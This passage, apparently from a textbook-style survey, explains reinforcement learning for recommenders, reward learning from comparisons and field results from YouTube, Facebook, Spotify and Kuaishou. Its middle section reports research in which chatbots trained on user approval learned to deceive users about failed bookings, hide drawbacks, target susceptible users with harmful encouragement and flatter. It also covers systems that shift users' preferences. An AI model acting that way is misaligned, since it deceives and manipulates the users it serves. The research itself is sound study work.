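| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer trusts | The designer has to choose the version |
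| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A Q-learner trained on clicks uses real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of cases where the change in the user is irreversible. They prove that if the changed user yields a higher average reward, real-time reward always makes influencing her optimal over a long enough horizon. The viewer who ends up clicking on 80% of partisan clips is one of these cases.

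Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it makes converting Bob worthwhile even for a system that plans only one step ahead, since only the converted Bob's opinion counts.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy can beat for some versions without being worse for others. This permits influence that every version would welcome, as they might welcome a good tutor's. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

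All eight notions either permit influence that the person might not want or are too cautious for practical use. The evidence comes from small invented cases, which prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve. They also point out that the mathematics may not contain the right answer. Retelling Bob's story so that the change is an improvement can reverse readers' judgement of it without altering any of the numbers.

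### Planning less and asking first

The simplest fix is to set γ = 0, so that the learner ignores future clicks and has no incentive to sacrifice immediate ones to change what a user wants. It can still change what she wants when no sacrifice is needed. Suppose a viewer clicks on 52% of partisan clips and 50% of varied news, and every partisan clip she is shown raises the first figure by half a point and lowers the second by as much. A learner with γ = 0 shows her partisan clips because she is slightly more likely to click on them, and after 50 clips the figures are 77% and 25%. Had the first figure started at 48%, this learner would have kept to varied news, while one with a high γ would have accepted slightly fewer clicks at first to get more later. In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-term one, though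 less far.

Short horizons create a different problem by rewarding clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later. Suppose 60% of viewers click a misleading headline and 50% click an honest one, but people who have been misled click on only 30% of everything they see afterwards. Clickbait then yields more discounted clicks overall only when γ is below 1/3. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

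With these numbers, a discount factor between a third and a half would avoid both clickbait and converting the viewer to partisan clips. But if she initially clicked on 40% of partisan clips instead of 20%, converting her would yield a higher return at any discount factor above a quarter, so no discount factor would avoid both.

Another approach, the initial-reward notion, is to ask users in advance what they want and hold the system to their answers. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Holding her to her first answer may be what she hoped for, but the same approach also reinforces bad ideas that people already have. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system asks, it will keep him one, and asking again next year won't help because he'll give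 the same answer.

A fixed standard doesn't remove the incentive to change people either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

Users might do better if they could say which kinds of influence they accept, for example "introduce me to new music, but don't make me angrier". Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change, which they list as a limitation.

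### Manipulation learned from thumbs

Language models trained on users' reactions raise the same problem, and experiments with them bear on the short-sighted fix. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, in conversations of only one or two steps. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The method, KTO, isn't Q-learning, but the researchers expect similar results from any method that optimises the same feedback.

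They tried four settings:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Users describe a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage users who reward encouragement |
| Users want a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or talk users out of the trip |
| Users ask whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Users ask political questions | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

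Only the third setting closely resembles the partisan-clip example, because there the chatbot's advice changes what users do and therefore how they rate it later. In the other settings, the chatbot mostly exploits weaknesses that users already have, so a penalty for changing users' preferences wouldn't apply to a lie about a booking.

In the first setting, when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot also learned to recognise them from their descriptions and targeted them with it, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. After this training, the chatbot scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

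Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot just switched from lying about bookings to casting doubt on the trip, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues found no significantly greater harm when they trained over as many as ten steps, which they attributed to unstable training. The harm in their experiments therefore didn't depend on long-term planning, so limiting the horizon wouldn't have prevented it. But their users were simulated, and, as with the political articles, the simulation determined in advance which behaviour would earn approval. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the harm. OpenAI's withdrawn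 GPT-4o update is some evidence from real use, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users seem to have contributed to its flattery.

### Whether real feeds change opinions

The incentive matters in practice only if recommendations can change what real users want. Most field evidence concerns political opinions, which researchers can measure with surveys, rather than tastes in music or films.

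The largest recent positive result comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active users in the United States to keep to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and assigned the feeds at random. This created two experiments, one on people who had been using the chronological feed and one on people who had been using the algorithm. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points:

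| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The estimates in the first column are less precise because they come from only 1,206 people, so the effect on views of Ukraine's president could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. Those people had also been using a feed that wasn't X's default, and they may react differently from other users.

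Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to change.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. This could also explain why an influential study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no detectable effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Like the second column, that study measured only the effect of turning the algorithm off.

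Other null results fit this explanation less easily. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments designed to resemble ordinary use of YouTube, in which brief exposure to one-sided recommendations caused little polarisation. According to *Opinion dynamics*, an experiment on Facebook that reduced the number of reshared posts also left polarisation unchanged. But Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed affected how people felt about the opposing party. The results may differ because the platforms differ, or because researchers changed different things for different lengths of time.

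Even the positive result on X supports only part of the argument about Q-learning. A learner that values future reward benefits from influencing people when the change lasts, and the accounts people kept following are a sign that it did. But X's system ranks posts by predicted reactions, without planning to change users, so the shift looks more like the unplanned drift caused by a short-sighted learner. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations with the algorithm on, but the experiment can't separate the effect of better post selection from any effect of people becoming easier to engage. Only the second effect would reward a Q-learner for changing people.

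Experiments on individual users also miss one way a feed could change what people want. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that when feeds rank by engagement, people who post learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A participant who switches to the chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards. If those posts affect both groups equally, comparing the groups will not reveal the effect, however large it is.

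## Learning from comparisons and combining many people's preferences

For every reward described so far, someone had to decide how much a click, a star or a survey answer should count. The main alternative is to ask people which of two results they prefer and have a program find scores that fit their answers. Engineers then don't have to choose weights, but the scores still depend on which pairs people compare and how the program combines the answers of people who disagree.

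### From answers to scores

Most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score, r, and assumes that people choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

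The program adjusts the scores to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. If 75% of people choose A over B, A's score will be about 1.1 higher than B's. When people compare sequences, such as two evenings of videos, r is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. A neural network usually calculates these rewards, so it can also score items that nobody has compared. This network is called a reward model, and its output replaces r in the Q-learning update.

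Unlike star ratings, comparisons also indicate the size of the gap between two items, which the model estimates from how often people choose one over the other.

### Backflips from 900 answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from comparisons could work for complicated tasks. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. A reward model learned from their answers while an agent learned from the rewards the model predicted.

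The researchers first used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the learner. With 700 answers, it did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as a learner that received the true reward. With 5,500 answers on seven Atari games, it matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They had no formula for a good backflip but could recognise one, and the training used 900 of their own answers and less than an hour of their time.

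People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some learners then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because each new batch of answers changed the reward. A Q-learner's estimates would still have been based on older versions of the reward, as they would be after X revised its weights.

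Developers of language models adopted the method, asking people to compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the main way of fitting language models to human preferences. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and use the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust the language model directly.

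### Comparing users' histories

Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, applied comparisons to recommendation. Nobody can tell how much one video contributed to a user's decision to come back next week, but it is much easier to tell from two histories which user is becoming more active. The researchers formed 20,000 pairs of histories, each covering 100 requests for recommendations, from the records of about 100,000 users of a short-video app.

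However, a script rather than a person compared these histories, by adding up engagement levels. For session length, the level was the number of requests in a session divided by that user's average, rounded down and capped at 5. For a user who averages ten requests, a session of nine scores 0 and a session of 20 scores 2. The reward model therefore learned to imitate an engagement formula. The experiment tests whether a program can turn judgements of long histories into a reward for each step, but not whether comparisons capture what users want.

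PrefRec beat the best of seven other methods by 21% on session length, 55% on how soon users returned and 30% on a mixture of the two. These figures come from reweighted logs, not a live test. The competing reinforcement learning methods seem to have used the same learned reward, so the gains probably reflect how PrefRec learned from that reward. They therefore don't show that a reward learned from comparisons works better than a hand-made one.

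The usual way of training the Q-values, which bases the next state's value on the action the new policy would take there, worked poorly. Xue and colleagues suspect that these actions differed too much from the logged ones for either the reward model or the Q-values to be accurate. They instead learned the next state's value only from logged actions and set it somewhat above the average for those actions. Like the pessimistic methods for old logs, this avoids relying on estimates for actions the log doesn't cover.

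### Rewards that fit the same answers

Even unlimited comparisons may not determine the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison between sequences of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the constant can change the best policy when sessions vary in length. In the earlier example of a song and 20 background tracks, adding 0.1 to every reward made the service switch to the background tracks. Comparisons of single tracks couldn't show which of the two sets of rewards was right.

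Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all episodes the same length. A music service can't do that, because listeners leave when they like. It could instead ask people to compare sequences of different lengths, such as five background tracks and no tracks at all. The model predicts that a listener will choose the five tracks half the time if each is worth 0, and 62% of the time if each is worth 0.1.

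In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards can't be distinguished using different kinds of data. They showed that perfectly consistent answers contain less information than inconsistent ones. Suppose a viewer always chooses A over B and B over C. Her answers fit scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, but they also fit 1, 0.1 and 0. If the service must choose between B and an even chance of A or C, B is better under the first set of scores and the gamble is better under the second. If her answers varied as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they would show which set was right, because she would choose B over C 71% of the time under the first set and 52% under the second.

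This works only if people's inconsistency reflects how close the items are. A distracted viewer who answers at random half the time will seem to have weaker preferences than she does. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this randomness by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

Q-values are also ambiguous because they average over what happens next. Suppose a recommendation makes half of users happy, for a reward of 2, and annoys the other half, for a reward of 0. With γ = 0, its Q-value is 1, and swapping the two rewards would give the same Q-value. If the service moves to a country where the recommendation annoys 80% of users, the correct value falls to 0.4, but the swapped rewards give 1.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from Q-values may be wrong by any amount wherever the chances of reaching each next state have changed.

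### Judging choices instead of adding up rewards

The formula for sequences assumes that people add up the reward in each one and tend to choose the larger total. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a sequence falls short of the best possible play. When outcomes aren't random,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

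where V is the value of a state under the best policy.

Suppose a robot is five steps from the exit of a maze and loses a point for every step, so V(start) is −5. If it takes two steps towards the exit, it loses 2 points and is then three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it also loses 2 points but is then seven steps away, so the regret is 4. The rewards add up to −2 in both cases, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between the two sequences at random, while the regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

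To test which model describes people better, the researchers taught online workers to steer a delivery van around a grid, then asked them to compare short drives. They analysed 1,812 answers from 50 people. On average, the regret model gave about 57% probability to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. The difference is small, and both models left most of the variation unexplained, but the regret model also tended to produce better driving policies.

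A listener may judge music in a similar way. She could enjoy two sequences of ten songs equally and still prefer the one that ended with an artist she wants to hear more of. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, and no viewer knows which of a million videos would have suited her best.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if an engineer assumes people are judging summed reward when they are judging regret, the program learns each action's advantage relative to the best one available. The best actions then score 0 and all others score less. A learner that ignores future scores (γ = 0) would already choose correctly, so the scores don't need to be added up over time. Adding them up can do harm, because comparing behavior of equal length doesn't reveal whether every score is off by the same amount. If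 every score is slightly too high, a longer route can earn more than a shorter one.

### What pooling does

Most reward models combine answers from many people without recording who gave them. Suppose 60% of users value item A at 1 and item B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average values are

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

A Q-learner that received these values as rewards would recommend B. But if the service asks people to compare the two items, 60% choose A. The Bradley–Terry model then scores A about 0.4 higher than B, and a learner trained on those scores recommends A. Compared with recommending B, this gives each person in the majority 0.1 more and each person in the minority 1 less.

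More answers wouldn't help, because a population with different values could give the same ones. If 60% of people valued A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, the comparisons would be the same, but A would now be better on average, by 0.96 to 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

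They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as a person's identity, mood or understanding of the question. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which spares most customers a minor annoyance but deprives a few of information they badly need.

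Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people compare all pairs equally often, the pooled scores rank items by Borda count, a voting rule that rates each item by its average share of wins against the others. An item's rank can therefore depend on which other items are included. The first row of the table gives each item's average share of wins when an item C is added to the first example, if the majority ranks the items A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

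| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| A's supporters claim to like B least | 60% | 40% | 50% |

B now beats A because everyone prefers B to C, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A service that included more weak items like C in its comparisons would raise B's score further. The second row also illustrates another weakness of Borda count, which is that A's supporters can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B.

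Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores learned from pooled comparisons rank items by average value if individual opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every item. The example with two items doesn't meet this condition, because most of the disagreement is about A. Average value also isn't a neutral standard, since using it requires assuming that a value of 1 means as much for one person as for another, and it gives extra influence to people with extreme preferences.

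One way to detect hidden context is to train a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. This method was tested on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. When the new model scored each answer by the low end of its range, that figure was 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

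### When every item loses to another

Pooled comparisons can also form a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three songs as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two thirds of listeners prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no scores can match all three majorities. The same is true of a single listener with circular preferences. The Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

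The balanced solution is to play the songs at random, each a third of the time. If listeners compare a random pick from this mix with any one song, the pick wins half the time. But a service that always plays A would lose to one that always plays C by two to one.

A Q-learner can't produce this mix, just as it couldn't learn to mix songs that listeners tire of. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets a slightly higher score and the learner always plays A, although 66% of listeners would rather hear C. Rewarding the learner for beating its own current choice would make it cycle from A to C to B and back to A.

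If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, the random mix and always playing A both average 0.5. But when the service always plays A, the second group only hears its least favourite song, whereas the mix gives every group its first choice a third of the time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose a method that aims for such balanced solutions. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

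π\* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π over π′)]

This policy does best against its strongest opponent, and is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for people's approval. Since this policy can draw with itself, no opponent can beat it more than half the time. In the example with groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the solution is to play A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. A small change in the population changes these proportions only slightly, while the choice based on scores can jump from one song to another.

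Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains a policy against a blend of its current and original versions. The policy and the blend each produce an answer, the preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer the policy's answer, and a policy gradient step makes preferred answers more probable. They prove that a version of the algorithm with a separate probability for each answer converges to the equilibrium of a slightly altered game that penalises straying far from the original policy.

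Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of online posts, with a large language model as the judge. The judge chose the best version's summaries over a conventionally trained model's about 60% of the time. They say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either approach is better, since the two used different models of preference.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) equates the equilibrium with the minimax or von Neumann winner from older voting theory. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators.

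Nash learning handles cyclic preferences but ignores how strong preferences are. In the example where 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, A beats B by 60% to 40%, so the equilibrium is always to recommend A. Adding the weak item C doesn't change this, so Nash learning avoids that problem with Borda count. But the preference model averages over all users, and the 40% who strongly prefer B are never recommended it.

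### A reward for each person

If the service knew which group each person belonged to, it could avoid these compromises. In the two-item example, giving everyone their favourite would raise the average value to 1, compared with 0.94 if everyone got B and 0.6 if everyone got A. In the cycle, every listener would hear her first choice.

It is hard to get enough answers from each person. It takes nearly 200 answers to distinguish reliably between a user who chooses jazz over folk 60% of the time and one who has no preference, and most of Cobot's users gave far fewer. Personalised reward models therefore pool answers across users, as matrix factorisation does. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's answers and represents each user by a set of weights on those functions. If there are two functions, one that rewards brevity and one that rewards warmth, the method estimates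 only two weights for a new user, using a few examples.

This approach can still miss an unusual taste, such as the jazz lover's dislike of live recordings. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that the people in the training data must differ in the ways that matter for later recommendations.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found an error in the code released with LoRe (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, 2026). The code formatted rejected answers differently from preferred ones, so the model could tell them apart by their brackets and quotation marks. Fixing the error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it was supposed to improve.

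They then built a method that splits each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part, and tested it on two datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. In one, half the users supplied at least 225 comparisons. The shared part predicted new choices about three percentage points better than the general reward model, but the personal part added nothing measurable. They also tried learning the personal part from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons for users who weren't in the original training data. It never improved on the shared part, and with five comparisons it worsened predictions by about one point.

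The method did work on artificial users with strongly opposed tastes, predicting 91% of their choices compared with 52% for a single shared reward. So it can find strong personal tastes if it can represent them. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real users may have weaker tastes, or tastes the method can't represent. People may also disagree less about chatbot answers than about songs, and if so, the result would be weak evidence about music services.

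The problem extends beyond one method. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading reward models struggle significantly when comparing two answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit a particular user.

A service with a good personal reward model wouldn't need to train a separate policy for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes how a shared system can generate several candidates and use the user's reward model to choose among them. But picking the highest of several uncertain scores brings back the bias towards scores that are too high by chance, and a reward model based on a few answers has large errors.

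### Telling people what they like to hear

An accurate personal reward model may learn that a user likes flattery. Suppose she chooses a flattering answer over an honest one 80% of the time, while users overall do so only 45% of the time. Her own model would score the flattering answer about 1.4 higher than the honest one, while a pooled model would score it lower. Pooling harmed the low-income students because their need was unusual, but it would protect this user from her unusual weakness for flattery.

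Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether people favor agreement in general when they compare answers. In three datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right, but there were exceptions. When users made unfounded moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and −2.3 in one from a study designed to capture diverse values. The way researchers ask for preferences may therefore affect how much people reward flattery.

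They also tested how information about the user affects a chatbot's answers, giving 14 language models 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement with doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

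These models received the profile in the prompt and didn't learn a separate reward for each user, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about personal reward models. A model trained on one person's approval would be rewarded more directly for agreeing with her, like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs up and thumbs down.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user's views. It recommends that in political discussions models recognise those views but also offer others where appropriate. A reward model that learns only from the user's choices will reward offering other views only if she tends to choose answers that disagree with her.

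## What platforms found when they used value-based learning

Several large companies have tried value-based learning on real users despite these difficulties. Most compared it with short-sighted ranking, which orders items by users' predicted immediate reactions, as a Q-learner with γ = 0 would.

### Ten videos at a time

YouTube's home page shows many videos at once, so each action is a slate, an ordered list of videos. With 100 candidate videos and ten places, there are 100 × 99 × … × 91 possible slates, about 6 × 10¹⁹. A Q-learner that treated each slate as a separate action would never show most of them. It also couldn't apply what it learned about one slate to another that differed by a single video, and it would have only tens of milliseconds to find the best slate before the page had to load.

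Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoid this problem with SlateQ, which learns a value for each video and uses those values to calculate the value of a slate. The method makes two assumptions about users. The first is that a user picks at most one item from a slate, with coming back for another counted as a new step. The second is that the reward and the next state depend only on the item she picks, so a row of upsetting thumbnails that she scrolls past is assumed to have no effect on her. Ie and colleagues think the second assumption is realistic for many recommenders, but accept that items people don't click may still affect them, for example by making them curious.

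Under these assumptions, the value of a slate A in state s is

Q(s,A) = Σ P(i; s,A) Q(s,i)

where the sum runs over the items in the slate. P(i; s,A) is the chance that the user picks item i from this slate, and Q(s,i) is the long-term value if she does. The item's value is the same in every slate, but the chance of picking it isn't, because items compete for the click. In the usual model of choice, each item has an appeal score v, and its chance of being the one picked is v divided by the total for the slate. "Nothing" counts as an item on every slate. YouTube already had a model that predicted clicks, which could supply the scores.

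An example from *SLATEQ*, a shorter paper by Ie, Jain and colleagues, shows how the competition works when there are two places to fill:

| Option | Appeal | Value if picked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Video A | 2 | 0.8 |
| Video B | 1 | 1 |
| Video C | 1 | 1 |

A slate of A and B is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.65, while a slate of B and C is worth (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. A would be the best choice if there were only one place, but the best slate of two leaves it out because it draws clicks away from a more valuable video. Linear programming can find the best slate in time polynomial in the number of candidates. A faster method is to sort the videos by appeal times value, but here that would put A first and miss the best slate.

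### Sarsa and Q-learning on slates

When a user picks item i, the learner updates that item's value:

Q(s,i) ← Q(s,i) + α[r + γ Σ P(j; s′,A′) Q(s′,j) − Q(s,i)]

In Sarsa, A′ is the slate that the system showed next. In Q-learning, it is the slate with the highest estimated value. Suppose a viewer watches a video for 5 minutes and then sees a slate of two videos worth 10 and 4 minutes, which she picks with chances of 30% and 50%. That slate is worth 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. If the best available slate seems to be worth 6.5 minutes and γ is 0.9, Sarsa's target is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 minutes and Q-learning's is 5 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 10.85 minutes. Q-learning's target is better if the learner will show that best slate in future, and worse if the 6.5 is an overestimate due to chance.

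Ranking by Sarsa's estimates gives a one-step improvement over the policy that produced the data. If engineers keep alternating between estimating and ranking, with enough exploration, the policy should in theory approach the optimal one. With Sarsa, they also don't have to search for the best slate during training.

Ie and colleagues compared the two on simulated users. Each user had a time budget, and satisfying documents used it up more slowly than disappointing ones. Users also became more interested, on average, in the topics they read about. A learner could therefore gain by steering users towards higher-quality topics, which is a benign case of changing what people want.

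| Method | Average engagement per session |
|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 |
| Short-sighted ranking | 166.3 |
| Sarsa | 172.1 |
| Q-learning with the best slates | 174.6 |

In a separate test, a Q-learner that treated each slate as one action had 1,140 slates to learn about. It reached 164.2, compared with 170.7 for Sarsa with item values.

Ie and colleagues also simulated users who read a slate from top to bottom, which the learners' model of user choice didn't account for. One version of Q-learning then scored 166.5, against 166.8 for Sarsa. The researchers suggest that Sarsa may be more robust because Q-learning uses the faulty choice model to search for the best slate, and so exploits the model's errors. The evidence is thin, since the gap is tiny and the versions of Q-learning trained on exact best slates still beat Sarsa.

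### The live test on YouTube

In the live test on YouTube, Ie and colleagues used Sarsa. The site then had about a billion users and a hundred million videos. One system picked a few hundred candidates for each user, and another ranked them by a combination of predictions, including how much the user would engage with each video right away. The researchers replaced that prediction with an estimate of the user's total engagement over a longer period and kept the rest of the formula the same. The state consisted of the user features and history that the ranker already used.

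People open the home page at irregular intervals, so the researchers discounted later rewards by elapsed time rather than by the number of visits. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, for instance, a visit a week later would count for about 48% (0.9⁷) of its full value.

For three weeks, a small share of users got the new ranking. They engaged more than users of the existing system, and the difference was statistically significant throughout. The size of the gain is published only in a graph, whose scale runs from 0.2% to 1.2%. The gain is small, but the existing ranker was already highly tuned.

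This is good evidence that estimating long-term values can beat short-sighted ranking on a very large service. It is weaker evidence about Q-learning itself, because the researchers tested Sarsa, whose targets don't include the max that causes Q-learning's overestimates. They didn't run Q-learning or a policy gradient method for comparison, and they didn't report asking users whether they were glad to have spent the extra time.

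### Notifications, playlists and return visits

Other companies have applied value estimates to different kinds of decision. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's reinforcement learning software and its use for notifications. Tomasi and colleagues tested their playlist agent on Spotify's listeners. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to bring Kuaishou's viewers back sooner.

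| | Facebook | Spotify | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Features of the person and the notification | Features of the listener, session and tracks | Profile, recent behaviour and candidate videos |
| Action | Send the notification or drop it | Add one track to the playlist | Set eight weights for ranking videos |
| Reward | Activity and interactions, minus a penalty for sending | Predicted chance of finishing the track | Time until the next visit, which should be short |
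| Algorithm | DQN | Modified DQN | Actor-critic |
| Baseline | Predictions of clicks and interactions | Existing playlist generator | Automatic search for good weights |
| Live result | "Significant improvement", without figures | No significant difference | 0.45% more app openings |

Facebook's task was the easiest for Q-learning because it had only two actions. The system sent a notification when Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by more than a set threshold. If someone would have opened the app anyway, sending therefore scored little higher than dropping, whereas a system that predicts clicks would give the notification full credit. The engineers automated changes to the threshold to keep the ratio of sent to dropped notifications close to the old system's, so the gain probably didn't come from sending more.

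At first the DQN did no better than the old system, but it pulled ahead as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues explain that a learner trained on another system's log gives unrealistic values to actions missing from that log. They also built a tool that checks, before any training, whether actions affect the state and whether the state helps predict the reward. If not, there is nothing to plan for and a simple bandit method would do. The tool caught many badly defined tasks, which suggests that engineers often struggle to express a real service as an MDP.

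Spotify's week-long test covered 2 million users and 4 million sessions. Listeners using the agent finished 10% more tracks per session than those using the existing system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 27% fewer to 47% more. Tomasi and colleagues aimed only to show that the two systems didn't differ significantly. With an interval this wide, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they performed equally well.

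The agent also had little chance to show what Q-learning can add, because it trained on a simulated listener whose reaction to a track didn't depend on the tracks before it. The best playlist for such a listener is the tracks sorted by predicted completion, so planning couldn't help. In an offline test on public data, that sort scored 2.46 predicted completions per session, the Q-learner 1.94 and a random order 0.98. Planning could help with a simulated listener who remembers earlier tracks, but using one made training much harder. Tomasi and colleagues expected an agent trained that way to do better, but estimated its live performance only by extrapolation. They couldn't use SlateQ because it assumes that a user picks one item, whereas a listener should play most of a playlist.

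### Learning the weights from return visits

Kuaishou's system ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, such as likes, comments and long views, and shows the six with the highest totals. For each request, a reinforcement learner sets the weights, each between 0 and 4. Engineers therefore no longer have to decide how much a like should count, and the learner doesn't have to compare millions of actions. Its critic estimates Q-values, and its actor learns to choose weights with high estimated Q-values.

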